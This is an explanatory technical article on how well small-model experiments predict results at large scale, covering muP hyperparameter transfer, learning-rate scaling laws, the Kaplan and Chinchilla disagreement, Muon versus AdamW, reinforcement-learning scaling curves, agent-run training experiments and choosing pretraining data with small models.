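The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The team shrank its width from 4,096 to 256 to make a proxy model with about 40 million parameters, then ran a random search over settings on the proxy. The whole search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. With settings transferred from the proxy, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and it scored about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

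Two other differences between the runs could each account for some of the improvement, though. The rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the muP model trained at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at the usual one. The experiment still shows that a search on a model 168 times smaller can find settings that work well at 6.7 billion parameters.

### The limits of transfer

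Yang and colleagues warned that settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, don't transfer, since the right amount depends on the data as well as the model. Weight decay also affects how well the learning rate transfers. The usual AdamW optimizer shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. muP lowers the learning rate of most layers in a wide model, so it also weakens their decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and found that the learning rate transferred well only when the decay was independent of it.

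*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) tested which of muP's changes matter by trying all 16 combinations of its four differences from the ordinary parametrization. Almost all of the benefit came from the learning rate of the embeddings. With that rate corrected, hyperparameters transferred about as well under the ordinary parametrization as under muP. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' explanation that embeddings train poorly when a developer lowers a single learning rate to suit the other layers, but it suggests that the rest of the theory matters less in practice.

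A more serious difficulty is that muP deals only with width, but developers also make models deeper and train them on more data. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether settings transfer across depth. In its tests, nGPT, a recent transformer variant, showed no learning-rate transfer until it was given a new parametrization. Longer training is probably the bigger problem, because the best learning rate falls as the number of tokens grows. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calls this a major challenge even in theory, and studies it in networks far simpler than a transformer. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) proposes transferring an "effective" learning rate that combines the learning rate with weight decay.

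### Fitting laws for the settings themselves

The main alternative is to let the best learning rate change and to measure how it changes. The developer finds the optimum at several model sizes and data amounts, fits a curve through the optima, and extrapolates it. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this with mixture-of-experts models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters and found:

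best learning rate ∝ N^−0.22 × D^−0.35

Doubling a model's parameters lowers the best learning rate by 14%, and doubling the training data lowers it by 22%. To save compute, the researchers trained each model on about 120 billion tokens and extrapolated its loss to 500 billion.

Zhou and colleagues then compared this law with muP on models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The fitted law gave better scores throughout training on two broad knowledge tests, one in English and one in Chinese. They also tried separate learning rates for the embeddings, hidden layers, output layer and expert router, and gained almost nothing. Their comparison with muP is the most realistic so far, but they had extended muP themselves to cover mixture-of-experts models, greater depth and longer training. A weakness in any of those extensions could have lowered muP's scores.

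Batch size seems to follow a simpler rule. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the best batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on model size. *Predictable Scale* (2025) also found that it depends mainly on the amount of data. However, batch size and learning rate interact. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), a larger batch raised the best learning rate, so a law fitted for one batch size gives the wrong learning rate for another.

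Fitted laws also disagree. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives a law based on models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters. For the same batch size, it predicts a learning rate about 60% higher than another developer's law does, even after a rough correction for their different schedules. The fit also changed substantially depending on which text was used to measure loss and which formula was fitted. Porian and colleagues' learning rates differed by a factor of two to three from those of a similar law by DeepSeek. These gaps may have a limited effect on a large run, since Porian and colleagues found that loss becomes less sensitive to such settings as models grow. They can distort the whole forecast when they affect the smallest models in a series, where loss is most sensitive.

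### How small runs misled the field

The most costly known failure of small-scale prediction was about how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that most of any extra compute should go to model size. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion.

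| Study | Best model size grows as | Parameters, for 1,000 times more compute | Tokens, for 1,000 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | 155 times more | 6.5 times more |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | C^0.50 | 32 times more | 32 times more |

For two years developers largely followed the first prescription. They built ever larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

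| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer and a slightly different mix of data, so the size of the gap doesn't measure the effect of the ratio of training data to model size alone. In a direct comparison at 10²¹ FLOP, a model of the size that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended also clearly beat one of the size that Kaplan and colleagues'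 law implied.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and loss drops noticeably as they do. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run and measured loss partway through, before the learning rate had come down, which made short training look worse than it was. The explanation was plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues never showed that the schedule changed the exponent.

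Porian and colleagues tested it by reproducing Kaplan and colleagues' set-up, using 16 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then correcting one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent of model size on one of their two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
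| Also match the learning rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, but tune the batch size, learning rate and one optimizer setting for each model size | 0.50 |

(The exponent in Kaplan and colleagues' raw data was 0.88, which they adjusted to 0.73 to allow for an unsuitable batch size.)

Kaplan and colleagues left the output layer out of their compute estimates. This layer is a small part of a large model but most of a tiny one, so the omission understated compute by about 10% for the larger models in the reproduction and 90% for the smallest. The warmup, a period at the start when the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Some small models should have finished training before then but had to continue past the warmup, which made it look as if small models needed a lot of data and larger ones needed little more. The fixed batch of about half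 a million tokens was also too big for small models and left them with only a few hundred updates. The schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected was the cause, changed the exponent by only 0.03.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar answer mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had also left embeddings out of their parameter counts. Pearce and Song estimated that a model with N non-embedding parameters has about 47,500 × N^(1/3) embedding parameters. By this formula, embeddings make up more than 80% of a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters, half of one with 10 million, and under 5% of one with 1 billion. Pearce and Song then assumed Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was correct, used it to generate artificial training curves for models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range, and removed the embeddings from the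 counts. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 instead of about 0.5.

The two teams agree that the schedule wasn't the main cause, but they differ on how much the counting explains. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to it. Porian and colleagues object that it explains only the rise from 0.5 to the adjusted figure of 0.73. Explaining the 0.88 in the raw data also requires the long warmup, which Pearce and Song didn't identify. Porian and colleagues' case is stronger because they retrained models at roughly the original scale, while Pearce and Song's own training runs stopped at 4.6 million parameters.

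All of these mistakes affected small models more than large ones, which is why they changed the exponent. An error that multiplied every model's compute by the same factor would have shifted the line without changing its slope. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found a similar pattern when they deliberately altered the parameter counts in Hoffmann and colleagues' data. The original conclusions held under sizable changes, but adding a constant to every count was among the most damaging, because the constant is a much larger share of a small model's count than of a large one's.

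Porian and colleagues' results suggest that small runs could have given Kaplan and colleagues the right answer in 2020 if the small models had been set up properly. Porian and colleagues' corrected experiment and the tuning behind it used about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute. From that they predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's budget to within 15% of the size that Hoffmann and colleagues chose.

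### How many recipes to test, and at what size

A developer with a fixed testing budget can try many recipes on tiny models or a few on larger ones. A simple model illustrates what this choice depends on. Suppose the developer tests n recipes at small scale and adopts the one with the best result. Suppose also that the recipes' true gains at full size follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ (tau), and that the small-scale results have a correlation of ρ (rho) with those gains.

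If the winner's small-scale result is z standard deviations above average, its expected gain at full size is ρ × z × τ. On average z equals m(n), the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. So:

expected gain = ρ × τ × m(n)

Suppose that each step up in model size raises the correlation but makes each test use ten times as much compute, so the following three plans use the same total compute.

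| Plan | Recipes tested (n) | Correlation (ρ) | m(n) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny models | 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.24 | 1.62τ |
| Medium models | 100 | 0.7 | 2.51 | 1.76τ |
| Larger models | 10 | 0.9 | 1.54 | 1.39τ |

The medium plan has the highest expected gain. Going from 10 recipes to 100 raises m(n) by 63%, which more than offsets the drop in correlation from 0.9 to 0.7. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 29%, which is not enough to offset the drop from 0.7 to 0.5. But if tiny models had a correlation of 0.6 instead of 0.5, testing 1,000 of them would be the best plan, with an expected gain of 1.94τ.

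Extra trials add less and less because each new recipe has to beat the best of all the earlier ones. The first 10 trials bring m(n) to 1.54, the next 90 add 0.97, the next 900 add 0.73, and another 9,000 would add only 0.61. By contrast, the expected gain is proportional to the correlation ρ, so raising ρ by 10% always raises the gain by 10%.

*Tensor Programs V* includes a real comparison of this kind, with hyperparameter settings in place of recipes. The same compute was enough to try either 5 settings directly on a translation model of 40 million parameters or 64 settings on a version a quarter as wide. Across 25 repeats of each search, the median score was 35.33 for the small-model searches and 35.00 for the direct ones (higher is better). The difference in reliability was larger, with a 25th-percentile score of 35.27 for the small-model searches and 33.62 for the direct ones. In the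 selection model, 64 tests beat 5 perfectly accurate ones as long as the correlation ρ is above about 0.5. Under the ordinary parametrization, the settings that worked best on the small model made the large one diverge. muP made the small-model search useful by raising the correlation without adding compute per trial.

Nobody has measured ρ for frontier models, because that would mean training many recipes at full size. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest published measure, decision accuracy, which is the share of pairs of recipes that small and large models rank in the same order. If results are normally distributed, correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 correspond to decision accuracies of about 67%, 75% and 86%. The paper found that decision accuracy is higher on benchmarks where the differences between models are large compared with the random variation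 between checkpoints of a single model. A developer can therefore raise ρ by measuring better as well as by training larger models.

The selection model also predicts that winning changes will tend to gain less at full size than they did in small tests. If small-scale gains have the same spread as full-size ones, the winner of 1,000 tiny tests will appear to gain 3.24τ but will average half of that at full size. Picking winners with an imperfect test would produce fading gains like those that worried Alex Paino during GPT-4.5's development, even if no gain depended on scale. If some gains do grow or shrink with compute, ρ is lower still.

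A developer can also test recipes in two rounds. Suppose it uses half of the same budget to train 500 tiny models and the other half to retest the best five recipes at the larger size. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, the expected gain is about 2.2τ, a quarter more than the best single-round plan gives. The tiny runs eliminate most of the bad recipes, and the larger runs catch some that only looked good at the tiny size. If both rounds share an error, such as a warmup that is too long for any small model, the second round will confirm the first round's mistakes.

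## Tests of whether architecture, optimizer and reinforcement learning results carry over to larger models

Retesting the best recipes on larger models can't correct an error that affects both rounds of tests, as poor tuning can. Lourie and colleagues measured how thoroughly researchers must tune small models before their losses reliably predict those of larger ones. Their main experiment had about 3,800 training runs. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 and 134 million to check their choices, and kept models with 268 million for a final test. For each run they drew the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and four other settings at random, which let them see which law a smaller search would have found.

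| Configurations tried per size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | Accurate |

Good settings are rarest for the smallest models, so finding them takes the most searching. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss (bits per character is the loss on another scale), compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including at least one such configuration at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. The 0.1-bit standard is loose, since the law's typical error on the 268-million-parameter models was about 0.004 bits.

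Lourie and colleagues also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which changing the settings affects the loss near its best value. This number fell to one as models grew. If noise between runs is negligible, the average gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of runs and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. A search that takes 100 runs when γ is 2 takes about 14 when γ is 1 and about 860 when γ is 3.

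Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws for predicting loss. Porian and colleagues found that counting the output layer changes the estimate of how best to split compute between parameters and data. Both findings can hold because loss is fairly flat around the best split, so a law can predict loss well and still get the split somewhat wrong.

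### Why extrapolation fails far from the data

The law successfully forecast the result for a model with 268 million parameters, eight times the size of the largest model used in the fit. To test forecasts for still larger models, Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mostly because their values for the irreducible loss E differed widely.

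The two laws below use invented numbers to illustrate the problem. One has E = 1.7 and the other E = 1.9, but both pass through the same points at the ends of the range the researcher tested.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Loss if E = 1.7 | Loss if E = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| 8 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| 64 (largest run) | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| 64 million | 1.90 | 2.04 |

In the tested range, the losses predicted by the two laws never differ by more than about 0.01. At a million times more compute, they differ by 0.14, and the first law predicts that a run would reach a loss of 2.04 with about 34 times less compute than that. Small runs can't show which value of E is right, because E matters most once the curve starts to flatten. A comparison of two recipes extrapolated this far therefore depends mostly on two poor estimates of E.

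Lourie and colleagues also worked out how to divide a tuning budget among sizes. They treated the fit as a straight line on logarithmic axes. With four evenly spaced sizes, the forecast for the next size up is then a weighted sum of the four measured log-losses, y₁ to y₄:

forecast = −½y₁ + 0y₂ + ½y₃ + y₄

An error at the largest size carries over in full to the forecast, while an error at the second size has no effect. For a forecast six steps beyond the largest size, the weight on y₄, the result at the largest size, rises to 2.5. The best plan puts most of the compute into the largest size and most of the runs into the smallest. In an example where each run uses four times as much compute as one at the size below, the largest size gets about 20% fewer runs than the next largest but more than three times the compute. The plan has not yet been tried, and the straight-line version assumes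 that E is known, so it doesn't solve the problem in the table.

### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the old question of where to put a transformer's normalization layers. These layers rescale the numbers passing through a network to keep them in a manageable range. In the original transformer, they come after each block's output is added back to its input (post-norm). In most later models, they come before the block (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, partly because its advantage is clearest in deep, expensive models.

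Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs at three sizes. If data grows in proportion to model size, a run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million.

| Parameters | Pre-norm runs | Post-norm runs | Combined cost, in 1-billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 128 | 511 | 0.01 |
| 34 million | 128 | 512 | 0.6 |
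| 134 million | 128 | 128 | 4.0 |

Pre-norm had the better scaling law over the sizes tested. It was also easier to tune, increasingly so as models grew. Many post-norm runs ended at a clearly worse loss, even at the largest size.

The long extrapolation didn't settle whether pre-norm or post-norm is better. If each design has its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually wins, at sizes beyond any that Lourie and colleagues trained. If both share one irreducible loss, pre-norm stays ahead. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it won where the data was reliable and because post-norm is harder to tune, which makes it worse in practice. Their reasoning is sensible, but they already knew which design the field had chosen. A harder test would apply the same judgement to a question whose answer nobody knows yet.

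### How an undertuned baseline creates a false gain

Papers often report that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, traced many of these gains to poorly tuned AdamW baselines. Several of the papers took their learning rate from GPT-3's recipe. For a model of about 100 million parameters, tuning that setting alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

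Suppose AdamW needs 4 billion tokens to reach a given loss with the copied learning rate and 2 billion with a good one, while a new optimizer needs 1.8 billion. The new optimizer appears 2.2 times as token-efficient as AdamW with the copied rate. Its real gain is a factor of 1.1, and the rest could be had by changing AdamW's learning rate.

Giving two optimizers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because the best settings can differ. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing optimizers partway through training can also mislead, because their loss curves can cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate falls.

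Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. For the smaller models, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They then estimated how many tokens AdamW would need to match each alternative.

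No alternative to AdamW had a gain above about 1.4. The best optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, had gains of about 1.4 at 130 million parameters, 1.3 at 300 to 520 million and 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, Muon's average benchmark score was 67.0, compared with 67.2 for AdamW. A scaling law fitted to these runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

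### The evidence on Muon at larger sizes

AdamW sets the size of each parameter's change separately. Muon treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix and adjusts the whole update so that it is about equally strong in every direction, which stops a few directions from dominating. Muon needs some extra computation at each step, but the model learns more from each batch.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that Muon's gain seems to fade as models grow because researchers scale its settings incorrectly. They adapted muP to Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. With these rules, all three optimizers had a gain of about 1.4 in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Under the ordinary parametrization, the gain quickly disappeared as models grew.

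This experiment shows that bad scaling can make a real gain vanish, but not that this happened in Wen and colleagues' work. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. By the same rule, the difference between gains of 1.4 and 1.1 is only about 1.2% in loss. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller ones. They checked the extrapolated AdamW settings with a full search, and the loss was within 0.003, or roughly 0.1%, of the best they found. They didn't check the Muon settings this way. Muon's loss would have to be about ten times further from its best to explain the whole difference, which is possible but not obviously likely. The lowest gain also came from models trained on eight times the usual amount of data, whereas Qiu and colleagues studied compute-optimal training.

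Later work mostly supports a lasting gain from Muon over AdamW. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found almost identical scaling exponents for the two optimizers, which implies that the gain stays constant with scale. The paper *Muon* (2025) reported a larger gain, but it matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's so that both could use the same settings, a kind of comparison that Wen and colleagues warn against. *LoopTitan* (2026) found that the gain shrank when a mixture-of-experts model of fixed size was trained for longer.

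| Study | What varied | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters | 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters | About 1.4 throughout |
| *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* | Training compute | 1.55, with parallel curves |
| *Muon* | Model size | About 2, rising slightly |
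| *LoopTitan* | Length of training, up to 20 billion tokens with AdamW | 1.53, falling to 1.39 |

Using fewer tokens or FLOP doesn't always save time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on the language models when the researchers compared training time. The standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues cite better implementations that keep the extra work of such optimizers below 10%. Muon may also suit large clusters of chips, which process big batches. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that Muon's advantage persisted with very large batches.

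Developers have also used Muon on far larger models, including Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. A version of Muon can therefore train a very large model stably, but there was no matching AdamW run to measure how much compute it saved. The better-tuned studies seem to support a 1.3- to 1.5-fold gain at moderate sizes, and the gain at the frontier is still unknown.

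### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss keeps falling slowly with more compute, but the share of problems that a model solves can't exceed 100%, and in practice it often levels off well below that. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R on held-out maths problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

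Here C is compute, measured in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A change to the recipe can raise the ceiling, make the model approach it faster, or both.

A recipe with a higher ceiling can look worse in a short test. In this invented example, both recipes start at a pass rate of 0.20 and have B = 1.5. The fast recipe gets halfway to its ceiling of 0.55 after 2,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one takes 5,000 GPU-hours to get halfway to its ceiling of 0.65.

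| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 4,000 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 8,000 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

A developer who stopped both runs after 4,000 GPU-hours would wrongly choose the fast recipe. No amount of compute raises that recipe's pass rate above 0.55, so the slow recipe's compute-equivalent gain is not finite above that rate.

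Khatri and colleagues found real examples of this. Small batches did better early on but levelled off lower than large ones. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000 slowed early progress and raised the ceiling. These were some of their other results when they changed the recipe of a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| A different formula for turning rewards into parameter updates (CISPO or GSPO in place of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
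| Higher numerical precision in the output layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time | Higher ceiling |
| Generating answers and updating the model continuously, so that chips are idle less | Faster, with a similar ceiling |
| Different ways of rescaling the rewards | Little difference |

The effects of individual choices depended on the rest of the recipe. The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost every version reached about the same performance ceiling, and they differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO lowered B, the measure of speed, from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling nearly unchanged. Higher precision also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. It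 helped again on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, so removing it after testing only the smaller model would have made the larger one worse.

The curve predicted longer training well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, leaving out the earliest part, and it predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645. When they continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. Three repeats of a shorter run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling. The kind of power law that researchers use for pretraining did much worse when fitted to the same half of the run, predicting that the model would eventually solve every problem.

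This forecast covered only a twofold increase in compute, compared with at least 10,000-fold for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. A forecast for Scout went from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. The researchers made each forecast by extending a run already under way, and left predicting a larger model from a smaller one to future work. A forecast is also of little use if training breaks down, and their original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of the model's answers exceeded the length limit.

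### Changes found by AI agents

An AI agent can run hundreds of small experiments without a person choosing each one. Fortune (2026) reported in March on an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had set to improve the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger, but still small, model and cut its training time by 11%. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, a newsletter article, reports that the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours, a speedup of about 1.12 times.

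Together, the 20 changes carried over to a larger model, on a project that Karpathy thought he had already tuned well. But the increase in size was small, and he reported only the combined effect, so some of the changes may have done nothing at the larger size, or even some harm.

Karpathy's agent had five minutes for each training run, and such a limit affects which changes improve the result. *AutoScientists* (2026) used teams of agents on a similar task with the same limit. One of the seven improvements the agents found was to cut the model from eight layers to seven. The smaller model completed 14% more training steps in the five minutes and reached a lower final loss. This helps when training time is very short, but it gives little reason to remove layers from a model that will train for weeks. The researchers didn't test whether the changes worked at other model sizes.

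In another experiment, some of the choices an agent made on a small model turned out to be wrong on a larger one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and then one with 22 million. Turning off mixup, a technique that blends training images together, raised the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points, but the larger model gained 0.77 points when the agent turned mixup back on. The agent didn't recheck its earlier choices until a person prompted it to. The task had also changed, from 10 kinds of image to 100, so the larger size may not have caused the reversal.

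Some newer systems test candidates at several model sizes during the search. *OPTScientist* (2026) looks for new optimizers by training models with about 50, 96, 201 and 514 million parameters, and gives the most weight to results from the largest because candidates that look strong at a small size can fail at a larger one. However, more searching can make an agent's discoveries less general. In *RSI-Opt* (2026), agents refined their methods for adjusting the optimizer on three training tasks. Performance on other machine learning tasks peaked early, then worsened as the methods became more specialised to those three.

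### Which changes carry over

A change is more likely to carry over to larger models if it improves something that works in much the same way at every size. Muon is a good candidate because large and small transformers both consist mostly of weight matrices. Learning rate was the only Muon setting that Wen and colleagues had to retune as they varied model size and data. For AdamW, they had to retune learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size, but could keep other settings the same, such as the momentum constants and the limit on gradient size.

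Changes that suit a particular training budget are less likely to carry over to larger models. For example, removing a layer helped because the run lasted only five minutes. The value of techniques that prevent overfitting, such as mixup, depends on the ratio of model size to dataset size, which often changes when a developer scales up.

Some useful changes show no benefit in a small test. Higher precision and better stability, for example, matter most when a run is long enough, or a model large enough, for small numerical errors to cause problems. A developer who keeps only the changes that help a small model will discard these. Khatri and colleagues kept several of them in ScaleRL for this reason, even though removing any one made little difference at 8 billion parameters.

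Gains that each carry over to larger models may not add up when combined. *OmniOpt* (2026) tested two refinements to the Muon optimizer. On standard transformers with 1 billion parameters, each refinement helped, and using both helped slightly more. On Gated DeltaNet, a different architecture, each still helped, but the gains did not add up. This is one reason to test the combined recipe before the final run.

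The effects of architecture changes are harder to predict. Their gains can grow with compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does, so a small test can underestimate a good design as easily as it can overestimate a bad one. Training models at several sizes can show whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale, but losses are comparable only when the training data stays the same, so Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model.

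## Tests of whether small models can choose training data for large ones

The evidence that equal loss goes with equal capability when the training data stays the same comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from models with different architectures, sizes, settings and training data. For each one they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. When the training data was the same, the two losses followed a single curve:

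benchmark loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size or optimizer settings barely shifted the curve. Even Mamba, which isn't a transformer, fell on almost the same curve as Meta's Llama, so a developer who lowers the loss with a new architecture can expect the benchmark results that usually go with that loss. But changing the training data did shift the curve, so two models with equal loss on the same text could score quite differently on the benchmarks.

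Researchers can't compare losses measured on different corpora, so they have to test every model on the same text, and the result depends on which text they pick. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined models trained on two well-known corpora, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss on C4, both sets of models scored the same on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage. When loss was measured on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared much better. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, switching from C4 to code reversed which training corpus looked better.

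Researchers can instead compare scores on the tasks themselves, but these scores are noisy and often hard to extrapolate. Lourie, Hu and Cho checked 46 tasks and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend. The pattern also varied between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one study and an uneven one in another that offered fewer answer choices.

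But a developer choosing between two corpora doesn't have to forecast either score. It only has to know which will be higher.

### How often small models pick the better corpus

Checking such a choice requires training large models on the rejected corpora as well as the chosen one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) did this with 25 corpora and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 1,050 models. Some corpora were standard collections such as C4, and others were variants with different filtering, deduplication or sources. The full runs used 100 tokens per parameter. The project took about 820,000 GPU-hours, almost twice the total used for SmolLM3.

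The team ranked the 25 corpora by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly identified the better corpus in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs. Each small run takes about 2% of the compute needed to train a model with 1 billion parameters, so testing all 25 corpora takes a little over half the compute of one large run.

In the selection model described earlier, a decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between small and full-size results. A developer who always chose the corpus that did best at small scale would get, on average, about 81% of the gain from a perfect choice. Many of the wrong decisions would be between corpora of nearly equal quality, so choosing the worse one would lose little performance.

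Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute spent on testing. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extrapolating it, but none led to better choices than ranking the corpora at one size with the same compute. This is surprising, because only a fitted curve can predict that one corpus will overtake another at a larger scale. The curves often crossed, but the team found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Fitting a curve to a few noisy scores probably adds about as much error as it removes.

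The largest models in *DataDecide* each took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses more than 100,000 times as much compute, and nobody has published a comparable test near that scale.

### Which benchmarks to trust

Some benchmarks need far more compute than others to give a reliable ranking. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, ranked the corpora consistently even when the test models used 100,000 times less compute than the target models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, did little better than chance until the test models were as large as the target models.

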